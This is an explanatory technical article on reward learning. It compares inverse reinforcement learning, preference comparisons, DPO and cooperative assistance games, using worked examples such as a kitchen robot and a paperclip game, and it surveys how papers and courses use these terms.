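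The log-ratio of the two policies still serves as a reward. Rawat uses a small example to show how much of the original reward it preserves. An agent must keep or replace an engine, and λ is 0.5. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1 for keeping the engine and −0.5 for replacing it, while DPO's implied rewards are 0.24 and −1.26. The difference of 1.5 is preserved, but the absolute values are not. At high mileage, the true rewards for keeping and replacing are 0.2 and −0.5, and the implied rewards are 0.30 and −0.40. The true reward for keeping a low-mileage engine is therefore 0.8 higher than for keeping a high-mileage one, but the implied reward is slightly lower.

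The same applies to prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Choosing a good response to a prompt doesn't require knowing that amount. But someone who uses the implied rewards to decide which of two prompts received the better answer may get a meaningless result.

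### What else could she have done?

For a demonstration, the sum in the denominator of the choice formula covers everything the cook could have done, so calculating it requires information about her options and where each would have led. Rawat and Rust describe how the classic version of maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method based on this formula, does this. For each guess at the reward, it computes the value of every action in every state, predicts how often the person would end up in each state, and adjusts the guess to bring the prediction closer to the demonstrations. This requires a full model of the environment. Newer methods use sampled transitions instead, so they need data on how the environment responds but not an explicit model of it.

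Suppose the cook makes soup ten nights running. If she likes soup and sandwiches equally and could have made either, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, so the robot should infer that she prefers soup. But if there was no bread in the house, she would have made soup whatever her tastes, and the robot can learn nothing from the ten dinners about how much she likes sandwiches. A robot that wrongly assumes there was bread will become confident that she prefers soup when it has no evidence that she does. With comparisons, the robot shows her both options, so it doesn't have to guess what they were.

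Demonstrations are easy to interpret in some environments. With driving, for example, researchers can largely tell from a road map which routes a driver could have taken and where each turn leads. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published use of IRL, researchers learned people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

With comparisons, the model of the environment matters later, when the reward is turned into a policy. Rawat simulated a worker who accepts or rejects jobs that differ in pay and amenities, and who can only say which of two stretches of a career is better. Rawat fitted a neural network reward to 5,000 such comparisons, and exact planning on that reward achieved 99.9% of the best possible value. DPO, which had no model of how jobs begin and end, stopped improving at about 95%. This was a toy problem with 112 states,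 and the result needn't carry over to text, where the effect of an action is trivial to predict. But it shows that two methods with the same choice model can perform differently because only one of them can plan.

### What unlimited data would settle

Even if an algorithm has the right options, the right environment and the right model of human error, many reward functions may still fit its data. Potential-based shaping is the standard example. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state s, with zero for states where the task is over, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

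R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. The agent receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving.

A cook at an empty counter can start soup or slice bread, and then has to finish the dish she started. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Her original reward is 0 for starting either dish, 4 for finishing the soup and 3 for finishing the sandwich. Let Φ = 2 for the state "bread sliced" and 0 for all other states. The reward for slicing bread becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and the reward for finishing the sandwich becomes 3 + 0 − 2 = 1.

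| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing bread | 0 | 1.8 |
| Finishing the sandwich | 3 | 1 |
| Discounted total for the sandwich | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Discounted total for the soup | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Chance that she prefers the whole soup clip to the whole sandwich clip | 71% | 71% |
| Chance that she prefers a clip of slicing bread to a clip of starting soup | 50% | 86% |

An optimal cook makes soup under both rewards, so her dinners can't distinguish them, however many we observe. A Boltzmann-rational cook's dinners can't either, because she makes soup 71% of the time under both. Comparisons of whole meals also come out the same under both rewards. Comparisons of one-step clips do distinguish them, because the clips end before a later step subtracts the bonus. In general, shaping changes the total reward of an n-step fragment by γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), because the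 terms in between cancel. Comparing two fragments that start in the same state but end in different ones can therefore reveal the shaping.

This result depends on the cook scoring only what happens in the clip. If she instead judges slicing bread by the sandwich it will become, she compares 2.7 with 3.6 under either reward, so her answer again doesn't reveal the shaping.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how precisely different kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons, can determine a reward function R. The analysis assumes unlimited data, a finite and fully observable environment, and people who behave exactly as modelled, with a known β where the model has one.

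| Data | How far it determines R |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that gives every optimal action some probability | Up to optimality-preserving transformations |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Boltzmann comparisons of possible fragments | Up to a mask of impossible transitions |
| Boltzmann comparisons of possible full trajectories that begin in a starting state | Up to k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions |

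"Up to" means that the data can't distinguish R from any reward function that these changes would produce, but can rule out all others. The changes are:

- An optimality-preserving transformation replaces R with any R′ for which some function Ψ of the state satisfies E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action, with equality exactly when a was optimal under R. Put simply, the best actions stay best and everything else may change.
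- S′-redistribution moves reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average.
- A mask lets the reward take any value on the transitions it covers. A transition is impossible if the action can never have that result, and unreachable if the agent could never get to it from a starting state.
- Potential shaping is k-initial if Φ has the same value, k, in every starting state.

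Comparisons of fragments reveal far more about the reward, but only under generous assumptions. The judge must be willing to compare clips of any length, even a single step with an empty clip, and must see each pair often enough to reveal the exact probability of each verdict. Her mistakes help because their frequency shows how large the reward gap is. If she prefers soup 71% of the time, the gap is 0.9, whereas if she never erred, her choices would show only that soup is better. Skalse and colleagues show that perfect comparisons of fragments always leave at least the scale of the reward undetermined, and in some environments much more.

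Developers learn less from comparisons in ordinary RLHF than from either kind in the table. People usually compare complete responses, not fragments, so developers can't detect shaping within a response. People also compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves one unknown constant per prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues found. Skalse and colleagues' result for full trajectories, by contrast, allows comparisons across starting states. So the claim that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations may be true for robot clips, but it doesn't automatically apply to chatbots.

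### The same reward in another kitchen

Ambiguity that does no harm in one environment can cause serious problems in another. Suppose a robot has learned the shaped reward as a value for each action in each state, with 1.8 for slicing bread at an empty counter. It moves to a kitchen where the knife is so blunt that slicing leaves the loaf whole and the counter empty. It can now earn 1.8 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 18, compared with 3.6 for soup. It will therefore keep slicing forever, whereas under the original reward it would have made soup.

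Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that explain behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. They describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged "ant". After imitation training that mixed the reward with the dynamics of the original body, the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. A method designed to separate the reward from the dynamics produced a reward from which the ant learned a new way to crawl.

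Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for demonstrations. For the actions whose consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, you can choose any expected rewards, and some reward function will both fit the old demonstrations perfectly and give those actions the chosen rewards in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the result of an action as well as the action itself. Fragment comparisons do better, because they fix the reward of every transition that was possible in the old environment. But they can't fix the reward of a transition that was impossible there, such as a failed cut in the old kitchen.

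Watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine her reward up to a constant, as Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 (cited by Rawat and Rust).

### Both methods need a theory of mistakes

Observing people in varied environments doesn't help justify the assumption that they choose better options more often. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A cook who makes soup every night may love soup and plan well, hate soup and consistently choose what she likes least, or want nothing and make soup regardless.

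Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to find the right reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. "She wants nothing and just does this" is hardly longer than that description, so it is among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of her tastes and biases is longer, and reversing both the tastes and the planner adds almost nothing to its length. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one, but it still puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks simplicity is enough.

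Judging options is also a form of behaviour, so the problem extends to comparisons. In the Boltzmann formula, reversing the signs of both β and r leaves every probability unchanged, for any number of options. Researchers avoid this by assuming that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one that can't be derived from observation alone.

The right assumption about human error may differ between demonstrations and comparisons. A cook who oversalts her soup out of habit may still prefer the less salty of two soups when she tastes them side by side. Her demonstrations then suggest that she wants more salt, and her comparisons suggest that she wants less. A robot that explains both with the same random error will infer that she wants something in between, which she doesn't. Giving each kind of data its own β would account for different amounts of random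 error, but not for a habit.

### Where the merger does no harm

Treating the two problems as one is mostly harmless if the goal is a good policy in the same environment that produced the data. Skalse and colleagues find that, with unlimited data and a correct model of the person, optimal demonstrations, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations and Boltzmann comparisons all contain enough information to compute an optimal policy, even if some ambiguity about the reward remains. Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments may not be enough, because they may not show how much better one option is than another, which matters when an action's outcome is uncertain. Treating the problems as one is also harmless in software that combines several signals, provided that each signal keeps its own set of options, grounding and model of error.

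Treating the two problems as the same is risky for anyone who wants to reuse the reward in a different environment or treat it as a record of what a person values. It can also mislead someone deciding what data to collect. Skalse and colleagues prove that when two kinds of data each resolve some ambiguity about the reward that the other can't, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. A researcher who regards demonstrations and comparisons as the same thing has no reason to look for such pairs.

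## How does an assistance game differ from learning a reward and then optimizing it?

A machine can learn a reward from demonstrations or comparisons and then maximize it, whereas in an assistance game it learns the reward as it works. Mathematically, reward learning is a special case of an assistance game in which all the learning comes first. But once the machine has finished learning, it can no longer use its uncertainty about the reward, and it loses the abilities that depend on learning more later.

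### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a two-player Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with two decision-makers. The game consists of

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

The table explains these symbols, using the kitchen in which a cook wants either a sandwich or soup.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
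|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | The ingredients prepared so far |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Preparing one unit of an ingredient, or doing nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Whatever the two prepare appears on the counter |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Sandwich and soup |
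| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward that both players receive | 1 if they make the dish that θ stands for, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities of states and values of θ, which both players know | An empty counter and even odds on the two dishes |
| γ | The discount on later rewards | How much better it is to eat sooner |

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ, and only the human is told θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions.

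This definition includes no separate reward for teaching or learning. The human teaches only if it will get her more of what she wants later, and the robot learns for the same reason. A solution is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot. The optimal pair is the one they would choose if they could agree on a complete plan before she found out what she wanted.

### Why the robot only has to track its belief

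Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may have to reason about what the other believes, what the other believes about her beliefs, and so on. CIRL mostly avoids this because θ is the only private information. The human has seen everything the robot has seen, so if she knows how it interprets her actions, she can work out what it believes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to her private θ to choose her action. A coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies, so finding the optimal pair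 amounts to finding the coordinator's best policy. Only θ is hidden in this POMDP, which has |S| × |Θ| states.

In any POMDP, the decision-maker can act optimally using only its current belief about the hidden state. The coordinator has the same evidence about θ as the robot, so it has the same belief. Therefore, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state of the world, the robot's belief about θ and, for the human, θ itself. The robot doesn't need to remember the order in which the cook reached for the ingredients, only the probability it now assigns to each dish.

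This result assumes that the human follows her half of an optimal pair of policies. A real cook may get irritated by the third question and stop answering carefully. A robot working with her would have to track her patience as well as its belief about what she wants for dinner.

### Wanting the coffee, and teaching someone to make it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed CIRL to correct two flaws in using plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for value alignment. One is that a robot might adopt a person's wants as its own, such as wanting coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward easily fixes this.

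The other flaw is that IRL assumes people act as though nobody were learning from them, which rules out most teaching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and point out what to do if someone has left the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup itself while the teacher watches, even if the coffee turns out badly.

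### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows why a person might deliberately give a demonstration that isn't the best she could do. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two items, which can be two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If they make p paperclips and q staples, the reward is

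θp + (1 − θ)q,

where θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much she prefers paperclips. The robot starts with a uniform belief, so it considers every value of θ equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. An expert demonstrator, who maximizes her own immediate reward, makes two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour concludes only that θ is below 0.5. The remaining values average 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, because an expert would do this only if she valued both equally. It then makes 50 of each.

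| When θ = 0.49 | Expert | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The human makes | 2 staples | 1 of each |
| Reward from her items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| The robot makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Reward from its items | 45.9 | 50 |
| Total reward | 46.92 | 51 |

The teacher gives up 0.02 immediately and gains 4.1 later. The robot concludes that θ is 0.5, which is slightly wrong but leads to a better decision than the true, vaguer conclusion that θ is below 0.5.

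The values of θ for which teaching pays follow from the three possible totals. With the robot's share included, the human is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each item, and 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. She should make one of each whenever 51 is the largest:

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92, or about 0.446;

51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92, or about 0.554.

She therefore makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an expert would do so only at 0.5. If the robot knows that she teaches this way, it has no reason to change its responses. After two staples, its average estimate of θ is about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still best. After one of each, its average estimate is still 0.5. Each player is responding as well as possible to the other, which Hadfield-Menell calls a pedagogic equilibrium.

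The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always optimal, but it doesn't show that they usually lose much reward. The human changes her demonstration for only about 11% of the possible values of θ. Averaged over all values, the total reward rises from 69 to about 69.3.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

Teaching made much more difference in a grid simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A simulated human steered a robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The reward for each square was a weighted sum of features that measured how close the square was to certain points on the map, but the robot didn't know the weights. It estimated them with maximum-entropy IRL and then maximized the estimated reward.

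The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights for maps with three features and for maps with ten. For each set, they compared an expert demonstration with one designed to teach. The teaching algorithm first calculated how much of each feature the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with the true weights. It then chose a path that balanced immediate reward against matching those amounts. In one example, the teacher visited both good areas, while the expert went straight to the best one and stayed there, so the robot learned little from the expert beyond where that area was.

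The results are from Hadfield-Menell's thesis. Regret is the reward the robot missed because it didn't know the true weights. The last column shows how far the estimated weights were from the true ones.

| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Teaching | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Teaching | 4.3 | 13.3 |

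With three features, teaching almost eliminated regret. With ten, it cut regret by nearly three-quarters but reduced the error in the weights by only about 13%. The robot's behaviour could improve far more than its estimate of the reward function because quite different reward functions can lead to similar behaviour.

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, so these figures show what a very well-informed teacher could achieve, not how people teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do predict that experienced users will start to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn, but they warn designers not to assume that users behave like experts.

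In both of these examples the robot learns first and acts afterwards. The robot on the grid runs an ordinary IRL algorithm, and only the human behaves differently. So a reward-learning system can get the benefits of teaching without continuing to learn while it works.

### What happens to uncertainty when learning stops

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this two-phase arrangement an apprenticeship game. The robot works alone in the second phase, called deployment, and they prove that the optimal robot then acts on the mean of its belief about θ.

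The reason is short. Let b(θ) be the probability that the robot gives to each θ when learning ends. If it follows a policy π, its expected total reward is

Σ_θ b(θ) E[Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_t; θ)].

The human has left, so nothing the robot sees from now on depends on θ. A given policy leads to the same states and actions, with the same probabilities, whatever θ is. The robot can therefore average the rewards before it plans:

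E[Σ_t γᵗ R̄(s_t, a_t)], where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ).

This is an ordinary Markov decision process with one known reward function, R̄. In the paperclip game, where the reward is linear in θ, averaging the rewards gives the same result as using the average θ. If the human makes two staples only when θ is below 1/3, then after seeing two staples the robot's belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, and it acts as if θ were 1/6. When the reward isn't linear in θ, the robot has to average the rewards themselves.

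Uncertainty still affects the average, so it can lead the robot to compromise. But two robots with the same average behave identically, however much their beliefs differ. Suppose one robot is certain that θ = 0.5, while another gives equal probability to θ = 0 (the human wants only staples) and θ = 1 (the human wants only paperclips). If learning has ended, both make 50 of each item and expect a reward of 50.

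If each robot can ask her one question before it starts, the robot that is certain gains nothing from her answer. The unsure robot can use the answer to make 90 of the right item, which raises its reward from 50 to 90, so it should ask as long as doing so reduces its reward by no more than 40. The two beliefs lead the robots to act differently only because they can still learn something.

A designer can make uncertainty about the reward matter after learning has stopped by changing the robot's objective. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah notes that a system trained by IRL could maximize its reward in the worst case, or in the fifth-worst case out of a hundred, instead of its average reward. Such a robot would avoid actions that score terribly under some plausible reward functions, but it would still have no reason to consult the human or wait for more information.

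### Reward learning as a special case

Reward learning can be described as an assistance game with two phases. In the first, the person gives demonstrations or comparisons, and in the second, the robot optimizes the reward it learned from them. IRL is then the robot's best response to a human who demonstrates as if she were alone.

Shah and colleagues make a similar connection in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They define reward learning as a system with one part that interacts with a person to estimate the reward and another that maximizes the expected reward under that estimate, which can be a probability distribution. They show that this is equivalent to "two-phase communicative assistance", an assistance game in which, roughly, the human first communicates what she wants and the robot then acts on it. In practice, a reward model usually supplies a single best-fitting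 reward function rather than a distribution, and that function need not be the average of all the reward functions that the data allow.

Reward learning is a kind of assistance game, so anything true of every assistance game is true of reward learning. But many of the attractive claims about assistance games are true only of those in which the human can still provide information while the robot acts. In such games, the robot can ask a question halfway through a task, or defer to a person who reaches for the off switch because it treats her action as information. These behaviors don't carry over to a robot whose learning phase is over.

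Such a robot also doesn't fit what Russell's research centre proposes. According to the centre's progress report, CHAI (2020), a system should have no fixed, known objective, even internally, but a conventional reward-learning system has one by the time it starts work.

### One policy that both learns and acts

Shah and colleagues argue that designers should want systems that learn and act within a single policy. They give three main benefits that existing models of assistance offer and reward learning doesn't.

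In an assistance game, a robot can make plans that depend on what it will learn later. "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie.

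A system with separate parts for learning and acting can't form this plan. Suppose the three fillings are equally likely to be right, and the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the robot chooses a filling now, its expected reward is 1/3. If it waits and asks, its expected reward is 1, minus a penalty for the delay. But the acting part treats the current reward estimate as final. It calculates that the pie will be worth 1/3 whether or not the robot waits, so it has no reason to wait.

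A robot that plans and learns together can also tell which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a household robot that uses reward learning and tries to find out everything about its owner's reward function. It sensibly asks what time she likes to eat dinner, but then asks what colour she would paint the house and where she would like to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All of these questions are relevant to her reward function, but most of the answers will never affect what the robot does. To recognise this, the robot has to predict what situations it will meet and what it might do in them, which is the job of the part that chooses actions. A designer could give the robot a list of useful questions, but would then be doing this part of the planning for it.

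The third benefit is that the robot can learn from what a person is doing and help her with it straight away. While she cooks, it might start by loading the dishwasher, which is useful whatever she plans to make. When it notices her collecting the ingredients for a pie, it fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly criticize autocomplete assistants such as Copilot for predicting the user's next action instead of taking an action that complements it.

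Reward learning can achieve some of this, but more slowly. Shah acknowledges that a robot could watch somebody bake a whole cake and then help the next time. For a short task that people repeat often, the difference might be small. It is greater when a task is long, happens only once, or depends on something the person can't say in advance.

Shah and colleagues argue that alternating between the two parts, for example with ten steps of learning followed by ten steps of acting, doesn't work. They included this arrangement in their paper because people kept suggesting it. The robot does get new information, but neither part is planned with the other in mind. The robot may still put cherries in Alice's pie while acting, since it doesn't plan for the questions to come, and it may still ask about Martians while learning.

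### Training a system and describing what it does

Shah distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is mainly a way to train a system, from the argument for assistance, which concerns what the system does once it is trained. Treating RLHF and assistance games as rival methods is therefore too simple. Developers could in principle use RLHF to train an assistant that asks useful questions and revises its plans as it learns what the user wants. They could also use it to train a system that estimates a person's goals and then pursues that estimate without further input.

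So the use of a reward model in training doesn't determine which kind of system results. If people reward good clarifying questions, training could produce an assistant that asks them, but the mathematics of assistance games can't show whether it does. That depends on the behaviour training actually produces. Shah and colleagues study agents that are already optimal. They ask whether an optimal assistant would be what people want, and leave open how to build one.

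### The cost of computing the answer

Optimal assistance is very hard to compute. The robot has to keep a probability for every reward function that Alice might have and update all of them whenever she acts. It also has to plan for the different things it might learn. Turning the game into a POMDP makes it easier to solve than a general game with private information, but POMDPs are still difficult to solve.

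The coordinator in the proof also has many options to consider at each step, because it has to choose a rule that tells the human what to do for every possible θ. In the kitchen, she has four actions and might want either of two dishes, so there are 4² = 16 rules. Combined with the robot's four actions, this gives 64 options. With ten dishes, there would be more than four million.

Malik and colleagues removed this part of the problem by using the fact that the human knows θ. Once the robot has a plan, an algorithm can calculate her best action for each θ without trying every rule. This leaves only the robot's four actions to consider at each step, however many dishes there are. The method still finds an optimal pair of policies, but the robot has to plan over beliefs about every dish.

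Real tasks have many more possible goals than early studies of assistance games did. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, those studies used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their own assistant, which helps people build in Minecraft, faces about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. No computer could store a separate probability for each, so an assistant on this scale has to approximate. Shah still thinks AI systems should reason as the assistance model suggests, but doesn't plan to work further on the mathematics and thinks looking for algorithms that solve assistance games directly is a less valuable use of time.

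### The cost of a wrong model of the person

Like reward learning, an assistance game needs a model of how people behave, and errors in that model can be serious in either case. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes several results on such errors. Skalse and Abate proved that inference from an incorrect model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward function. Hong and colleagues showed that when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

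A robot in an assistance game must also predict how the person will respond to it. Designers can in theory calculate an optimal pair of policies, but they can program only the robot and cannot make the person follow her policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their reduction of the game to a POMDP.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives an example in which it would be disastrous for a person and a robot to follow different plans. The person guides the robot across a map that has no lava and two equally good routes. Later, the robot will have to choose between a map with lava and a map without. It considers her equally likely to like lava or hate it. If they have agreed that one of the routes means "avoid lava", she can choose that route to warn the robot about lava, even though the first map has none. Without an agreement, she may as well pick a route at random, and the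 robot learns nothing about lava.

Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither player can do better by changing policy alone, but the agreement is better. The opposite agreement, in which the same route means "choose lava", would work equally well. If the person uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot will make the wrong choice every time. Hadfield-Menell reports a similar problem when the person is still learning what she likes. Treating her actions purely as messages can give the best possible learning performance, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the messages wrongly.

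A robot can also make mistakes if it assumes that a person is teaching it when she isn't. In the sandwich-or-soup kitchen, a cook who wants to help the robot learn should start with bread if she wants a sandwich and with tomatoes if she wants soup. Both dishes need bread, so the robot can prepare some in the same round, and she and the robot can always finish in two rounds. If she started with meat, which both dishes also need, they might need three.

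A robot that expects this kind of teaching will be certain she wants a sandwich as soon as she reaches for bread. But suppose she isn't thinking about the robot and picks at random among the units her dish needs. If she reaches for bread first, there is still a 3/11 chance that she wants soup, which the robot has ruled out. If she then reaches for tomatoes, which no one making a sandwich would do, the robot can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, because every dish now has a probability of zero.

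Designers can prevent this by having the robot assume that people sometimes act at random. The robot will then recover from a misunderstanding but learn less from each action of a good teacher. In the navigation experiment, regret was lowest when the robot assumed a moderate amount of randomness. A robot that assumed purely random behaviour learned nothing, while one that assumed perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that would have led to the same path.

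## How do current papers, surveys and courses use the terms?

Many people learn these terms from a lecture, a course or the background section of a paper, and never read the papers that introduced them. This section covers sixteen such texts: three research papers, two surveys, six sets of university lecture materials, two textbooks, an AI safety course, an encyclopedia entry and an overview of the field. Several are undated, and the rest are from 2020 to 2026. They are not a random sample, so they show which usages exist but not how common each one is.

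Some of these sources keep the terms distinct. Others use one name for two methods, two names for one method, the name of a part for the whole, or an old name for a method that has changed. Several merge the terms in the title but distinguish them in the body.

### One name for two methods

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to learn "from human demonstrations and/or preferences". The paper's experiments show why it matters whether a robot gets demonstrations or preferences. In a simulated town, a person and a robot search buildings for gunmen. At each building, the robot recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first, and the person decides. Sending it in prevents injuries but takes about 15 seconds. The recommending robot uses a Bayesian form of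 IRL to estimate how much the person cares about health compared with time.

Her decisions are neither demonstrations of the whole task nor verdicts on a pair of clips, and the robot's advice influences them. Bhat and colleagues therefore assume that she simply follows the advice with probability t, her level of trust, and otherwise makes up her own mind. If q is the probability that she would choose the recommended action by herself, she takes it with probability

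t + (1 − t)q.

Suppose t is 0.6 and she would use the armoured robot 30% of the time without a recommendation. When the robot recommends it, she uses it 72% of the time. A robot that treated these choices as ordinary demonstrations would infer that she worries about injury much more than she does.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) merges IRL with learning from human preferences, and this affects its argument that older methods are not enough. In the paper, a language model writes reward functions for teams of simulated agents. The introduction describes IRL and preference learning together as "recovering reward functions from expert demonstrations", then argues that good demonstrations of teamwork cost too much to collect. This is a fair objection to IRL, but it doesn't apply to preference learning, because a judge can compare two attempts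 by the agents themselves without anyone demonstrating the task.

The paper's related work section describes the two methods correctly. Its separate objection to comparisons is that people judge teamwork inconsistently and struggle to tell which agent deserves credit, so the paper still has a case for its own method. But someone who read only the introduction would dismiss comparisons for a reason that applies only to demonstrations.

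Lecture titles also blur the terms, but less harmfully. Toussaint's (2024) *Inverse RL*, a lecture for a robotics course in Berlin, covers inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The title suggests that all three are IRL, but the lecture itself separates them. It places CIRL under value alignment, uses IRL to mean inferring a reward from demonstrations that are at least roughly optimal, and describes PbRL as starting from comparisons of behaviour.

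Newer names have the same problem. One slide in McGill's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* is headed "Direct Preference Optimization", the name of Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a language model on people's recorded comparisons. Its diagram shows a different method, by An and colleagues, who first train a model to predict which behaviour people prefer and then use it to train the policy. The slide cites both papers and mentions several others that appeared at almost the same time. Neither method uses a separate reward model, but the one by An and colleagues still uses a separate model of people's judgments.

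### Two names for one method

One slide in Brown's *Inverse RL and Reward Learning* is headed "Reward Learning (Inverse Reinforcement Learning)", as if the terms were synonyms. The next slides define IRL strictly as taking demonstrations from an optimal policy and recovering a reward function that makes that policy optimal. But later slides headed "Inverse Reinforcement Learning" introduce T-REX, which starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX fits a reward to pairs of these demonstrations with the Bradley–Terry model, just as developers fit a reward model to comparisons of chatbot responses.

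T-REX is therefore called IRL, although its data and formula are those of PbRL. This difference allows it to outperform the demonstrator. In an Atari driving game, the best of 12 ranked demonstrations scored 84, and the policy trained on the learned reward scored 520. A reward function that made the demonstrator optimal could not have led to this, because no policy would earn more than the demonstrator under it. T-REX instead learns to reward what the better demonstrations have more of, and the agent can then do more of it than any demonstration did.

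A follow-up method, D-REX, is even harder to classify. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy's actions, and assumes that the noisier attempts are worse. This produces as many ranked attempts as the algorithm needs without anybody judging them. Calling D-REX "preference-based" suggests that a person compared the attempts, while calling it "IRL" suggests that the demonstrator was close to optimal, when D-REX assumes only that she was much better than random.

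The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) also overlaps with "reward learning". Van Roy (2025) writes in *Reward Learning*, lecture notes from a course on Markov decision processes, that people sometimes use "RLHF" for the whole process of learning a reward function and letting it guide actions. On that definition, a robot that infers a reward from watching a cook and then maximizes it is doing RLHF. A lecture on alignment at UC San Diego defines RLHF much more narrowly, as estimating a reward function with the Bradley–Terry model and then running a policy-optimization algorithm on it. That definition excludes the robot, because the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to comparisons and the robot only watches the cook.

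Kaufmann and colleagues use an even broader definition of RLHF, which also covers methods that never learn a reward. A reader can therefore learn quite precisely what happened from "We used RLHF", or almost nothing, depending on where the writer learned the term.

### A part named for the whole

"Imitation learning" is the most common umbrella term in the teaching materials, but it causes confusion because "imitation" is also the name of one of the methods it covers. IEEE's encyclopedia entry *Imitation learning* treats IRL as one family of imitation methods, which recovers what the expert was optimizing instead of copying her actions. Classifying IRL this way suits apprenticeship learning, but it fits less well when researchers want the reward function itself.

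*Imitation Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the term as learning a policy directly from expert demonstrations, without an explicit reward. About half of the notes then cover learning rewards from comparisons, RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), none of which fits that definition. IRL appears only as the source of one problem, which is that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The notes present the Bradley–Terry model as the assumption that solves this. It does rule out a reward of zero, since under a zero reward a person would choose each option in a pair half the time. But comparisons still leave other ambiguities, such as an unknown constant added to the reward for each prompt.

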